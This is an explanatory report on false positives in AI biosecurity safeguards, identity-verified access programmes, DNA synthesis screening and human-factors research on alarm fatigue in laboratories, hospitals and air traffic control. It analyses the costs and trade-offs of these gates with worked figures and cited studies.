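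The false positive rate also depends on which requests count as sound. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the content is outside the restricted topics, so it treats blocking a vaccine researcher's virology question as correct. If the retrained gate in the table blocks every dual-use request, its false positive rate by this definition is 425 in 9,000, or 4.7%. But nearly all of the 1,000 dual-use requests would come from honest scientists. Counting those as sound too raises the rate to about 14%, and for the scientists who send them the rate is close to 100%.

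Anthropic has described the 85% in two ways. In August, it described the figure as the fall in biology-related fallbacks. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September announcement of the next model, it wrote that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. These two measures can differ, as in the middle row of the table, where total fallbacks fall by 85% but blocks on everyday questions fall by 95%.

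The same announcement gives a similar figure for cybersecurity, where Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in one place and about 60% fewer interventions per session in another. That fall came partly from a policy change, as Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search for software vulnerabilities. A developer can reduce its flags by making its detector more accurate, but it can also do so without improving the detector, by accepting more misses or deciding that some requests are no longer hazards.

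To separate these explanations, a tester could run BioSecBench-Refusal on the old and new versions of the gate. Anthropic could also audit random samples of real traffic, both the fallbacks and the requests that Fable 5 answered.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 kept the August biology safeguards, so questions about life sciences research and development still went to Opus models. By November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2. The company's product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* still directs life scientists who need advanced capabilities to a verification programme.

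The product page also gives a rough measure of how much the gate lowers performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Both are the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. The gap is only 0.7 points, but it is averaged over the whole test. If the safeguards affected one task in 50, the average score on those tasks would have fallen by about 35 points.

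A protein designer who is blocked by Fable and moves to the weaker Opus 5.5 may lose more from that model's own biology filter than from its lower ability. In Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, scored 82.6%, so on this one task the difference in ability alone would matter very little. But in early November, Opus 5.5's filter still refused 43% of the harmless prompts in SecureBio's test.

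### Making identity part of the decision

Anthropic runs the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP) for professionals. Members get models whose safeguards permit professional research and development in biology but still block other kinds of misuse. The gate then uses a provenance signal, the requester's verified identity, as well as the content of the request.

Verification works by changing the base rate of harmful intent among users. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask the public model a virology question means harm, that blocking an honest user causes a loss of 10 units, and that answering a malicious one causes a loss of a million. The gate should block a question if more than about one in 100,000 of the people asking it means harm, so it blocks this one. If only one in a million verified users means harm, the gate should answer the same question for them, even though the classifier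 and the estimated losses are the same.

To lower the risk that far, the programme must be 100 times less likely to admit a malicious applicant than an honest one. If it admits 80% of honest applicants, it can admit no more than 0.8% of malicious ones. Nobody can measure that rate directly, because there are too few known attackers to test it on. An identity check shows who a person is and where they work, but not what they will do with the answer.

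Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by the launch of Fable 5.1. Only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 at that point, and the company said it was working with the government to admit more American and international partners. With Mythos 5.2, life sciences researchers can apply.

Several groups are still likely to be left out. Anthropic says the access is for vetted organisations, which may exclude biologists who work alone. Scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve cannot legitimately use any of its models. Mythos users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days by default, which could deter a laboratory with confidential patient records or an unpatented drug. Anthropic is building a system that would keep the data on the customer's own infrastructure. In the meantime, it is honouring some existing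 cybersecurity customers' agreements that it will not store their data, but it has announced no such exception for biologists.

Any estimate of the false positive rate should include these exclusions. If 60% of legitimate professional researchers joined the programme and it let through 98% of their requests, the public gate would still stop the other 40% of researchers. If everyone made requests equally often, about 41% of legitimate research requests would remain blocked, although the false positive rate calculated from the programme's own records would be 2%.

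OpenAI has a comparable scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is open to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before it grants access. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Institutions are easier to vet than individuals because they have safety committees and a reputation to protect, so both schemes probably favour well-established laboratories. Anthropic's separate discount plan for scientists similarly requires the head of an academic or non-profit laboratory to register first, after which they can add the other researchers.

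### The September 2026 misuse report

The strongest public evidence for strict gates comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Its biology section has five case studies of scientists who used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. All five cases involved people who bypassed the company's regional restrictions and, according to Anthropic, tried to obscure the purpose of their research.

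| Research | Possible benefit | How the safeguards responded |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to enhance chikungunya virus | Better vaccines and treatments | Blocked the application; Claude later helped to edit related papers |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Earlier recognition of dangerous natural strains | Blocked on stronger models; the researcher used two of the weakest |
| Grant application on how poxviruses evade immunity | Ways to weaken the viruses | Allowed; Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
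| Catalogue and redesign of venom molecules | Painkillers and antidepressants | Largely allowed |
| Redesign of toxins for a national programme | Mostly described as therapeutic | Largely allowed |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The chikungunya application worried the company partly because a military institute would carry out the work. In the toxin case, the researcher asked Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports. Such secrecy is suspicious, but scientists also keep details vague to protect unpublished results.

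Anthropic banned the accounts without having to decide what the scientists intended. In the venom and toxin cases, it says it banned the users for evading or breaking its rules on supported regions. A rule about location is much easier to apply than one about intent, but it also blocks sound work by honest researchers in unsupported regions, whom the company does not count as false positives.

The report also mentions a wider search, in which Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were "ordinary civilian science", and some had notable dual-use potential. If seven of them had been worrying, a gate that blocked everyone with such an affiliation would have had a positive predictive value of 20%. These figures do not generalize to all biologists, because the search began with institutions that Anthropic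 already distrusted.

The case for Fable 5's broad block rests mainly on the last three rows of the table. Anthropic designed its older classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons, so it let through advanced work on new toxins and venoms. Stopping that work means blocking all of toxicology and molecular design, as Fable 5 does. Fable 5's gate would probably have diverted most of the five scientists' requests, and it would also have diverted requests from people searching for new painkillers.

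Anthropic also thinks that verified access is the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities, because a classifier cannot reliably recognise intent in these subjects. But the case studies also show the limits of verification, since the people involved were working scientists and the bird flu researcher had a credible institution. Anthropic notes that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive. Such people would pass an identity check and could answer every question about their purpose sincerely. An access programme that admits institutions must therefore judge their aims, which may be a question for governments more than for an AI company.

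It is unclear how much risk the blocks removed. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help, so the gate probably made a real difference. In the chikungunya case, the platform the scientists used sent refused requests to a competitor's model, and the research continued. None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos models. This is consistent with the gate being effective, but the researchers may have preferred models they could already use.

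Outsiders cannot check the cases because the report leaves out identifying details. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. The cases do show that scientists tied to some governments want these models and will break rules to get them, which makes the second premise of the catastrophic-loss argument more credible for a few subjects. They provide no estimate of how often an ordinary biologist's request is dangerous.

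Others worry more about who controls the gate. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Axios that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). The same article reports growing calls for the government to set safety standards. Consultation between AI companies and federal officials is currently voluntary. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, likewise objects that no law required Anthropic to act. A company that sets its own threshold can make it too strict as well as too lax, and a scientist whose work it blocks has no outside body to appeal to.

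### How DNA companies screen orders

An AI model can supply a design or a protocol, but many experiments also need DNA, which laboratories often buy from specialist companies. Most large suppliers screen both the sequence and the customer.

Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known genes, including genes from regulated viruses, bacteria and toxins. If the match is close enough, the software flags the order. A biologist at the company then examines what the matching gene does, because many flagged sequences are harmless.

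These false flags usually result from common ancestry. A dangerous bacterium shares many everyday genes, such as those for copying its DNA, with harmless relatives, so an order for one of these genes can match both. False flags seldom arise by chance, since there are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible sequences of 50 DNA letters, and two unrelated sequences of that length will almost never be identical. To reduce these false flags, some screening systems flag an order only if its best match is to a regulated organism, while others concentrate on genes known to contribute to disease. Screening shorter stretches of DNA catches more hazards but also finds more of these inherited similarities.

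Before any sequence is flagged, a DNA supplier typically confirms the buyer's identity, institution and delivery address, and compares the name with government lists of restricted parties. If the sequence raises a concern, the supplier asks what the DNA is for and may ask for evidence that the buyer's institution has approved the work. A vaccine laboratory can therefore receive a gene from a dangerous virus after a review. Fable 5's public gate would send a question from the same laboratory to a weaker model, however good the laboratory's reasons for asking.

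DNA companies can use this kind of escalation more easily than AI companies. Making and shipping a gene takes days, so an hour's review hardly delays the customer, whereas someone using an AI model expects an answer in seconds. DNA companies also receive far fewer orders than a popular AI model receives requests. Their reviewers have a definite sequence to examine, while a question to an AI model may reveal only a small part of a project.

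Suppliers rarely publish how many orders they flag or how many flags prove mistaken, so the cost can only be illustrated with assumed figures. Suppose a company flags 1% of 10,000 orders, and a biologist paid $80 an hour spends an hour reviewing each flagged order. The reviews cost $8,000, or 80 cents per order placed. That is trivial for a gene that sells for several hundred dollars, but it would matter more to a company selling very cheap DNA. If one flagged order in 1,000 were malicious, finding it would cost $80,000 in reviews, which is easily justified if the order could have led to an epidemic.

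US policy has relied largely on guidance and on conditions for federal funding. The Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and broadened it in 2023. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It set the screening length at 200 DNA letters, due to fall to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. In September 2026 Gounder still listed DNA screening as a gap in US safeguards.

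Gaps in DNA screening also affect the right threshold for an AI gate. If screening stopped 90% of the dangerous projects that depend on ordered DNA, the expected harm from the AI gate missing such a project would fall tenfold. The gate could then be set to block requests only at about ten times as high a probability of harm, which would allow much of the work now blocked as a safety margin. Stronger DNA screening would therefore help even biologists who don't order DNA. It would do less to stop projects like the bird flu research, because Anthropic thinks that group probably already had samples of the virus.

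## Laboratory experiments on how people respond to false alarms

In the DNA example, a biologist had to review 1,000 flagged orders to find one that was malicious. That calculation assumed the biologist would examine the last order as carefully as the first. Psychologists have tested assumptions like this since the 1980s, mostly with students who watch a simulated machine while doing another task. People often ignore alarms that are usually false, but they ignore far fewer of them when they can quickly check whether an alarm is true.

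### Compliance and reliance

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the cry-wolf effect in a 1984 book on false alarms. After several false alarms, people respond more slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, even if it is true. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) reports a similar pattern in public warnings, which become less effective over time at prompting early action for hazards with a high share of false alarms.

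Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, later distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when it is silent. Compliance should depend mainly on the alarm's positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true), and reliance should depend on its negative predictive value (the share of silences that are correct).

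The two ideas predict different responses to a lower threshold. If the threshold of the example gate from the first section were lowered until it flagged 16% of sound results instead of 5%, the gate would catch about 97% of bad results instead of 90% under the normal model. Correct flags would fall from 15% to 6% of all flags, but bad results would also become rarer among those that passed, falling from about one in 940 to one in 3,000. The cry-wolf effect predicts that reviewers would respond less to flags. Meyer's distinction also predicts that they would worry less about the results that passed, with good reason.

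### Matching the response to the alarm

In Bliss, Gilson and Deaton's *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding computer task while alarms of varying urgency appeared. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to this share, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

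Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while a person who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time. A reviewer who used matching with the example gate would act on a random 15% of its flags, so although the gate would flag 90% of bad results, the reviewer would stop only about 14% of all bad results.

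*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), a later series of four experiments, found less matching. Students ran a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies by doing sums and also handled a quality alarm. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty, so that between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true. Students first practised with feedback on each decision, and then saw the alarm's error rates.

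The 56 students in the first experiment had no way to check an alarm. On average, those with mostly false alarms seemed to match the share of alarms they answered to the share that were true, but individual students used different strategies. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. Of the 21 students whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time, 16 answered nearly all.

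### When people can check an alarm

In the second experiment, 80 new students could open a display that always showed whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order supplies. The third experiment made checks take about 14 seconds, and the fourth kept the shorter check but added another task. The third and fourth experiments had 60 students each. The table shows the most common response to an alarm.

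| Alarms that were true | No check possible | Check possible | Check possible, extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Ignore | Check | Check |
| 50% | Evenly split | Check | Check |
| 70% | Act | Check | Act |
| 90% | Act | Act | Act |

Letting students check the alarms nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. In the two groups with the most false alarms, no student ignored 90% of the alarms, and only two ignored more than half. When 10% of the alarms were true, students made the right decision on 98% of them. Nearly doubling the length of a check made little difference, but adding an extra task brought back some of the cry-wolf effect. With that task and 10% of alarms true, three of the 12 students ignored more than 90% of them.

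Checking alarms left students less time to place orders. In the three groups with the most false alarms, students placed about 61 correct orders when they could check alarms, compared with 75 when they could not. Manzey and colleagues call some of this "over-checking", which is consistent with the scoring. Students gained two points for a correct decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one. When 10% of alarms were true, checking an alarm instead of ignoring it gained 0.4 points on average, but students could have earned about 1.1 points by spending those eight seconds on orders. Checking would have been worthwhile if students had lost about ten points for a miss instead of two, and in a safety gate a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

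The students may have felt the same way. They accepted a 10% risk of acting needlessly on an alarm, but not a 10% risk of ignoring a true one, although the penalties were equal. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant made misses seem worse, or that people would rather act on an alarm than ignore it.

These results support giving reviewers at a research gate the evidence behind each flag in a form they can check in seconds. A provenance gate could show the reported number beside the log entry it should match. A biosecurity reviewer has a harder job, because no display can reliably show what a customer intends. The experiments tested only checks that were always right, so they don't show how much an uncertain check would help.

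### Do false alarms also reduce trust in silence?

If compliance and reliance are independent, false alarms should affect only how people respond to alarms. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 undergraduates. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place and pressed a key when a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in half of the trials. One group had no aid. The other three heard voice alerts from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The aid prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The aid prone to misses gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

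False alarms reduced compliance. Students took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm from the aid prone to false alarms, compared with 0.4 seconds for the perfect aid. Students without an aid responded to the same failures in 0.9 seconds, so this aid made students slower than having none. Misses did not slow responses to the alarms that sounded.

False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Yet they controlled the target worse than students with the perfect aid, even in trials when no alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues conclude that they were watching the gauge because they no longer trusted the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing had failed.

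Another possible explanation is that the students watched the gauge to be ready to judge the next alarm, since an alarm sounded in 72 of that group's 80 trials. Dixon and colleagues point out that this should have made the students' responses faster, but they were slower. They also suggest that the frequent sounds may have been distracting, or that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole aid as faulty. With eight students in each group, the experiment could not separate these explanations.

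Other experiments give mixed results on whether false alarms reduce reliance. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that they do. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, found that the effect may depend on what people think is at stake. They asked 72 students to find the number 3 in blurred images, with help from an aid and the option to pay for a second look. They told half the students that they were screening for cancer and the other half that they were sorting tissue. When the aid was prone to false alarms, the cancer group often took a second look, whether or not the aid had raised an alarm, while the tissue group did so much less. The difference was only just statistically significant.

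False alarms from one aid may also affect trust in another. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people monitor two gauges, each with its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. The results suggested that people did not judge the aids separately. If so, a laboratory that adds an unreliable gate could weaken its reviewers' response to a reliable one.

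False alarms are not always worse than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while watching for other aircraft on a collision course. With a neutral threshold, the alert made ten false alarms and ten misses for every 80 aircraft. With a lower threshold, it made 16 false alarms and four misses. The pilots complied less with the lower-threshold alert, but they tracked better and judged collisions more accurately.

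The two results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the extra false alarms brought no benefit because the perfect aid caught just as many failures. Wickens and Colcombe lowered the alarm threshold, so the extra false alarms came with fewer misses, and pilots had less reason to watch the display while the alarm was silent. A laboratory choosing a threshold faces the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. The outcome depends on whether people save more time by checking less when the alarm is silent than they lose to extra interruptions, and a very low threshold could reverse the pilots' result.

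### The 65% to 70% estimate

Engineers sometimes cite a rule that an automated aid stops helping when it is right less than about 70% of the time. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who collected 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. They scored a comparison as 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of 2 or −2 for studies that tested several levels of reliability. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability, the share of all decisions the aid got right. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 77%.

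These scores ignore how large each effect was, and whether an effect is significant depends partly on the number of participants. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) using effect sizes, which measure the change in performance in standard deviations. They dropped seven of the original 16 studies, mostly because these lacked a usable comparison with unaided work, and added three others. For 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the best-fitting line was

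effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%.

The new estimate was much less certain. Rein and colleagues resampled the 34 comparisons a million times and got a 95% interval from 39% to 72%. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because they treated comparisons from the same study as independent. All nine comparisons in which an aid made performance worse came from two studies by one research group, and one of those studies was the published version of Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Without the two studies, the data would contain no point at which an aid starts to do harm.

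Reliability also differs from positive predictive value, and Rein and colleagues found no clear relationship between positive predictive value and how much an aid helped. In one visual search experiment, only 23% of an aid's alerts were true, but the aid was right 75% of the time overall and greatly improved performance. In a simulated drone mission, 94% of another aid's alerts were true, but it missed a third of the failures and performance fell.

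The distinction matters even more when bad items are rare. The example gate with 585 flags correctly classifies 9,495 of 10,000 results, a reliability of 95%, although only 15% of its flags are right. A gate that never flagged anything would score 99%. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with FAA software that predicts when aircraft will come too close. The software scored above the 65% mark if they counted many pairs of aircraft that were never close, and below it if they counted none. Almost any research gate would pass a 65% or 70% test of this kind, so passing is very weak evidence that reviewers will take its flags seriously.

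### The Michigan meta-analysis and newer experiments

Schuler's 2024 University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, examined how reliability affects what people do instead of how well they perform. It combined 22 studies in which people did two or more tasks at once. For every ten-point rise in positive predictive value, people acted on about 7% more of the alarms without checking and checked about 5% fewer. For every ten-point rise in negative predictive value, they trusted about 9% more of the silences without checking and checked about 9% fewer.

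People switched from mostly checking alarms to mostly accepting them when about 70% were true. For silences, they switched when about 60% were correct. Schuler compares these figures with Wickens and Dixon's 70% and suggests that people check when it is worth the effort. But the resemblance may be a coincidence, because Wickens and Dixon measured overall reliability, which can be very different from an aid's predictive values. The data on checking also come from only three articles for alarms and two for silences, so the switch points could easily change with an easier check or a different task.

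Schuler then ran experiments to see how people adapt. In one, 125 people did a tracking task while looking for threats in images, with aids of five levels of reliability. They adjusted to the aid's errors trial by trial, and their behaviour moved closer to a theoretical optimum. They sometimes accepted less accurate threat detection so they could focus more on tracking. In a later experiment, people who were told about the aid's accuracy in advance adapted slightly faster than those who were not.

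People may adapt more slowly when an aid improves than when it gets worse. Schuler describes a 2022 experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues in which an aid for classifying vessels switched between 55% and 95% reliability. People's use of the aid fell more when reliability dropped than it rose when reliability improved. Reviewers may therefore not trust a gate immediately after a laboratory fixes its frequent false alarms.

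### Discounting or fatigue?

People may ignore an alarm because they have learned that it is usually false, which is called discounting and can be rational, or because the number of alarms has worn them out, which is called alarm fatigue. A more accurate alarm should reduce discounting, whereas a tired reviewer may need fewer alarms or shorter shifts. An experiment can distinguish the two causes by changing one factor at a time, such as the alarm's accuracy or the number of alarms.

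| Change in the experiment | If people are discounting | If people are fatigued |
|---|---|---|
| More alarms, same share true | Little change | Weaker response |
| Same number of alarms, fewer true | Weaker response | Little change |
| A rest, same alarm afterwards | Little change | Stronger response |
| Larger penalty for misses | Stronger response | Smaller change |

Manzey and colleagues did not design their experiments for this purpose, but their results suggest discounting rather than fatigue. Based on their error rates, the group with 10% true alarms would have had about 42 alarms per 100 containers, and the group with 90% true alarms about 72. The 10% group ignored the most alarms even though it would have heard the fewest. In the second experiment, students also ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first, whereas fatigue should have made them ignore more. The results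 of Dixon and colleagues are harder to interpret because the aid prone to false alarms sounded 72 times and the perfect aid only 40, so users of the error-prone aid faced more alarms as well as less accurate ones.

A third possibility is loss of vigilance, where people's attention declines during a long watch and they overlook problems whether or not an alarm sounds. To detect this, an experimenter can plant problems that the alarm misses, some early in a session and some late. If people find fewer of the late ones although the alarm's accuracy has not changed, their vigilance has probably declined. But they could also find fewer because they increasingly trust that no alarm means no problem, so the experimenter needs a comparison group with no alarm.

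Whether it is rational to discount an alarm depends on whose losses are counted. Under the expected-loss rule, an alarm that is right 15% of the time is worth ignoring if a miss is no worse than a needless response, but not if a miss is 50 times as harmful. A reviewer whose employer measures only speed may have good personal reasons to ignore such alarms, even though the laboratory would want every one investigated. More training about the alarm's accuracy would only confirm the reviewer's choice, so the laboratory would have to change the reviewer's incentives or make checking easier.

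People also discount alarms more than the evidence justifies. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people with an accurate aid (*d′* = 3) that also displayed its level of certainty. They performed about as well as the least efficient ways of combining a person's judgement with an aid's would predict, while pairs of people worked together much more efficiently. A reviewer's low response rate therefore doesn't prove that a gate is poor.

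### What student experiments cannot show about experts

Manzey and colleagues had students work for two blocks of about 13 minutes, or only one in the later experiments. An expert may hear the same alarm for years. Short experiments can show how people adjust to a new alarm, but not whether their response keeps weakening over months or recovers after a holiday.

Problems were also far too common in these experiments. In Manzey and colleagues' simulations, between 5% and 81% of containers were faulty, and half of Dixon and colleagues' trials contained a failure. At least one alarm in ten was therefore true. When a gate looks for one bad item in a thousand, less than 2% of its alarms may be true, and applying the students' response rates to it means extrapolating well beyond the data.

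Experts usually have information beyond the alarm itself. The students in the first chemical plant experiment could only guess which alarms were false, so ignoring half of the alarms meant ignoring about half of the true ones. A virologist might quickly recognise most of the false flags on DNA orders, in which case a low response rate could reflect good judgement. To find out, an experiment would have to measure responses to true and false alarms separately.

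The stakes and the effort of responding also differ. A student who missed a faulty container lost two points, while an expert's mistake could injure someone or end a career. Responding took the student one click, but stopping a real experiment can waste weeks of work. Experts might ignore fewer alarms because of the higher stakes, or more because of the lost work, so the results could understate or overstate how often they ignore alarms. Of the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues analysed, only one tested certified air traffic controllers.

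## Alarms in hospitals and air traffic control

Nurses, doctors and air traffic controllers work with alarms for years, and a mistake can kill someone. Studies of them can show whether trained people respond to false alarms as the students did. Nurses are often slow to answer alarms and doctors dismiss most drug warnings, although much of this is sensible because so few alarms need a response. Controllers showed no clear cry-wolf effect.

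### How many monitor alarms are false

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms. Most only displayed a message, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

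Four nurse researchers judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms, using the full heart trace and, where necessary, blood pressure and medical records. They found that 88.8% were false.

| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm that pumps no blood) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
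| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (rhythm from the lower chambers at 50 to 100 beats a minute) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

Drew and colleagues call these percentages false positive rates, but they are the shares of alarms that were false, so the positive predictive value of the six alarm types together was about 11%. In 48,173 hours of monitoring, a false alarm of one of these types occurred about once every four hours.

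A single patient produced 45% of the 12,671 alarms. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. The patient's heartbeat looked weak on most of the monitor's seven traces but was clear on one that the software could have used. The same was true of many other patients. A heartbeat was visible on at least one trace in 91% of the false asystole alarms that the researchers checked for one.

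Making the software count weaker signals as heartbeats could cause it to miss an emergency. When the lower chambers of the heart stop, the upper chambers may still produce small waves, which the monitor could count as heartbeats. Drew and colleagues suggest checking small waves against the pulse in the blood pressure or oxygen reading, which would add a second kind of evidence instead of just moving the threshold.

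Other alarms came from settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the hospital's standard limit of 130. The monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. A higher limit for this patient would have prevented thousands of alarms about a condition the staff already knew about.

### Do needless alarms slow nurses down?

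In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital, for a total of 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, staff to treat the patient or consult a colleague. In intensive care, 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable, compared with 1.0% on an ordinary ward. On the ward, 39% of all such alarms correctly described the patient's state, so most of the correct ones needed no action.

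The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and compared this with the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Needless alarms in previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
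| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

This looks like alarm fatigue, but the typical response time on the ward hardly changed. The median observed time was 9.8 minutes in the group with the fewest needless alarms and 8.3 minutes in the group with the most. The slowest responses differed more, with a quarter of alarms going unanswered for at least 18 minutes in the first group and at least 58 minutes in the last. Nurses seem to have left some alarms from the noisiest monitors unanswered for a long time while answering others as quickly as before.

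The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the children were. A nurse may also have known why a monitor kept sounding and had good reason not to hurry. The groups with 80 or more needless alarms contained only 27 critical alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

Bonafide's team followed this with a larger study of 38 nurses and 100 patients. The recordings lasted 551 hours, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the monitors raised 11,745 alarms, of which 50, or one in 235, were actionable. When the analysis accounted for several factors at once, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time, though other factors did.

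| Factor | Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 minutes | Anything else: 10.4 minutes |
| Patients per nurse | One: 3.5 minutes | More than two: 10.6 minutes |
| Earlier alarm that needed action | Yes: 5.5 minutes | No: 10.7 minutes |
| Family in the room | No: 6.3 minutes | Yes: 11.7 minutes |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 minutes | A year or more: 8.8 minutes |

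Bonafide's team thinks that nurses use such clues to judge whether an alarm signals a threat to life. Most of the differences fit that explanation. For example, waiting is safer when a parent is at the bedside and can call for help. The monitors produced about 21 alarms per patient per hour, so a nurse caring for three patients would have to respond about once a minute to answer every alarm immediately.

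The larger study is better evidence than the first, but it does not rule out alarm fatigue. It covered a single ward, so it did not retest the result from intensive care, and two hours is too short to detect a habit that forms over years. Experienced nurses took twice as long to respond as new ones, perhaps because they judged alarms better or had stopped expecting them to matter. Separating these explanations would require comparing how quickly the two groups respond to actionable alarms alone, but 50 such alarms are too few for a reliable comparison.

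### When is it right to dismiss a drug warning?

Hospital and clinic software warns doctors when a prescription may interact with another drug or trigger an allergy, but doctors can usually override the warning. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite alert override rates of 49% to 96%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis, also describes overriding as the usual response.

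An override rate does not show how many overrides were mistakes. Suppose a doctor overrides 950 of 1,000 warnings, a rate of 95%, and the prescription should have been changed in 50 of the 1,000 cases. If the doctor accepted the warnings in those 50 cases, all 950 overrides were justified. If the doctor accepted 50 warnings at random, about 47 of the overrides were mistakes.

Many overrides are justified because the warning is wrong or badly timed. A patient's record may list an allergy to a drug the patient has since taken safely. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examines how to use records of tolerance to find such cases. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a patient's home medicines that appeared if a doctor opened the form before the pharmacist had finished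 with it. Changing the alert threshold would not fix either problem.

The software also affects how often people override alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. The system stopped 97% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. Doctors may have taken mandatory alerts more seriously because they concern more serious problems, but these alerts may also be harder to dismiss. If a laboratory makes its flags hard to override, it will see few overrides even if most of the flags are wrong.

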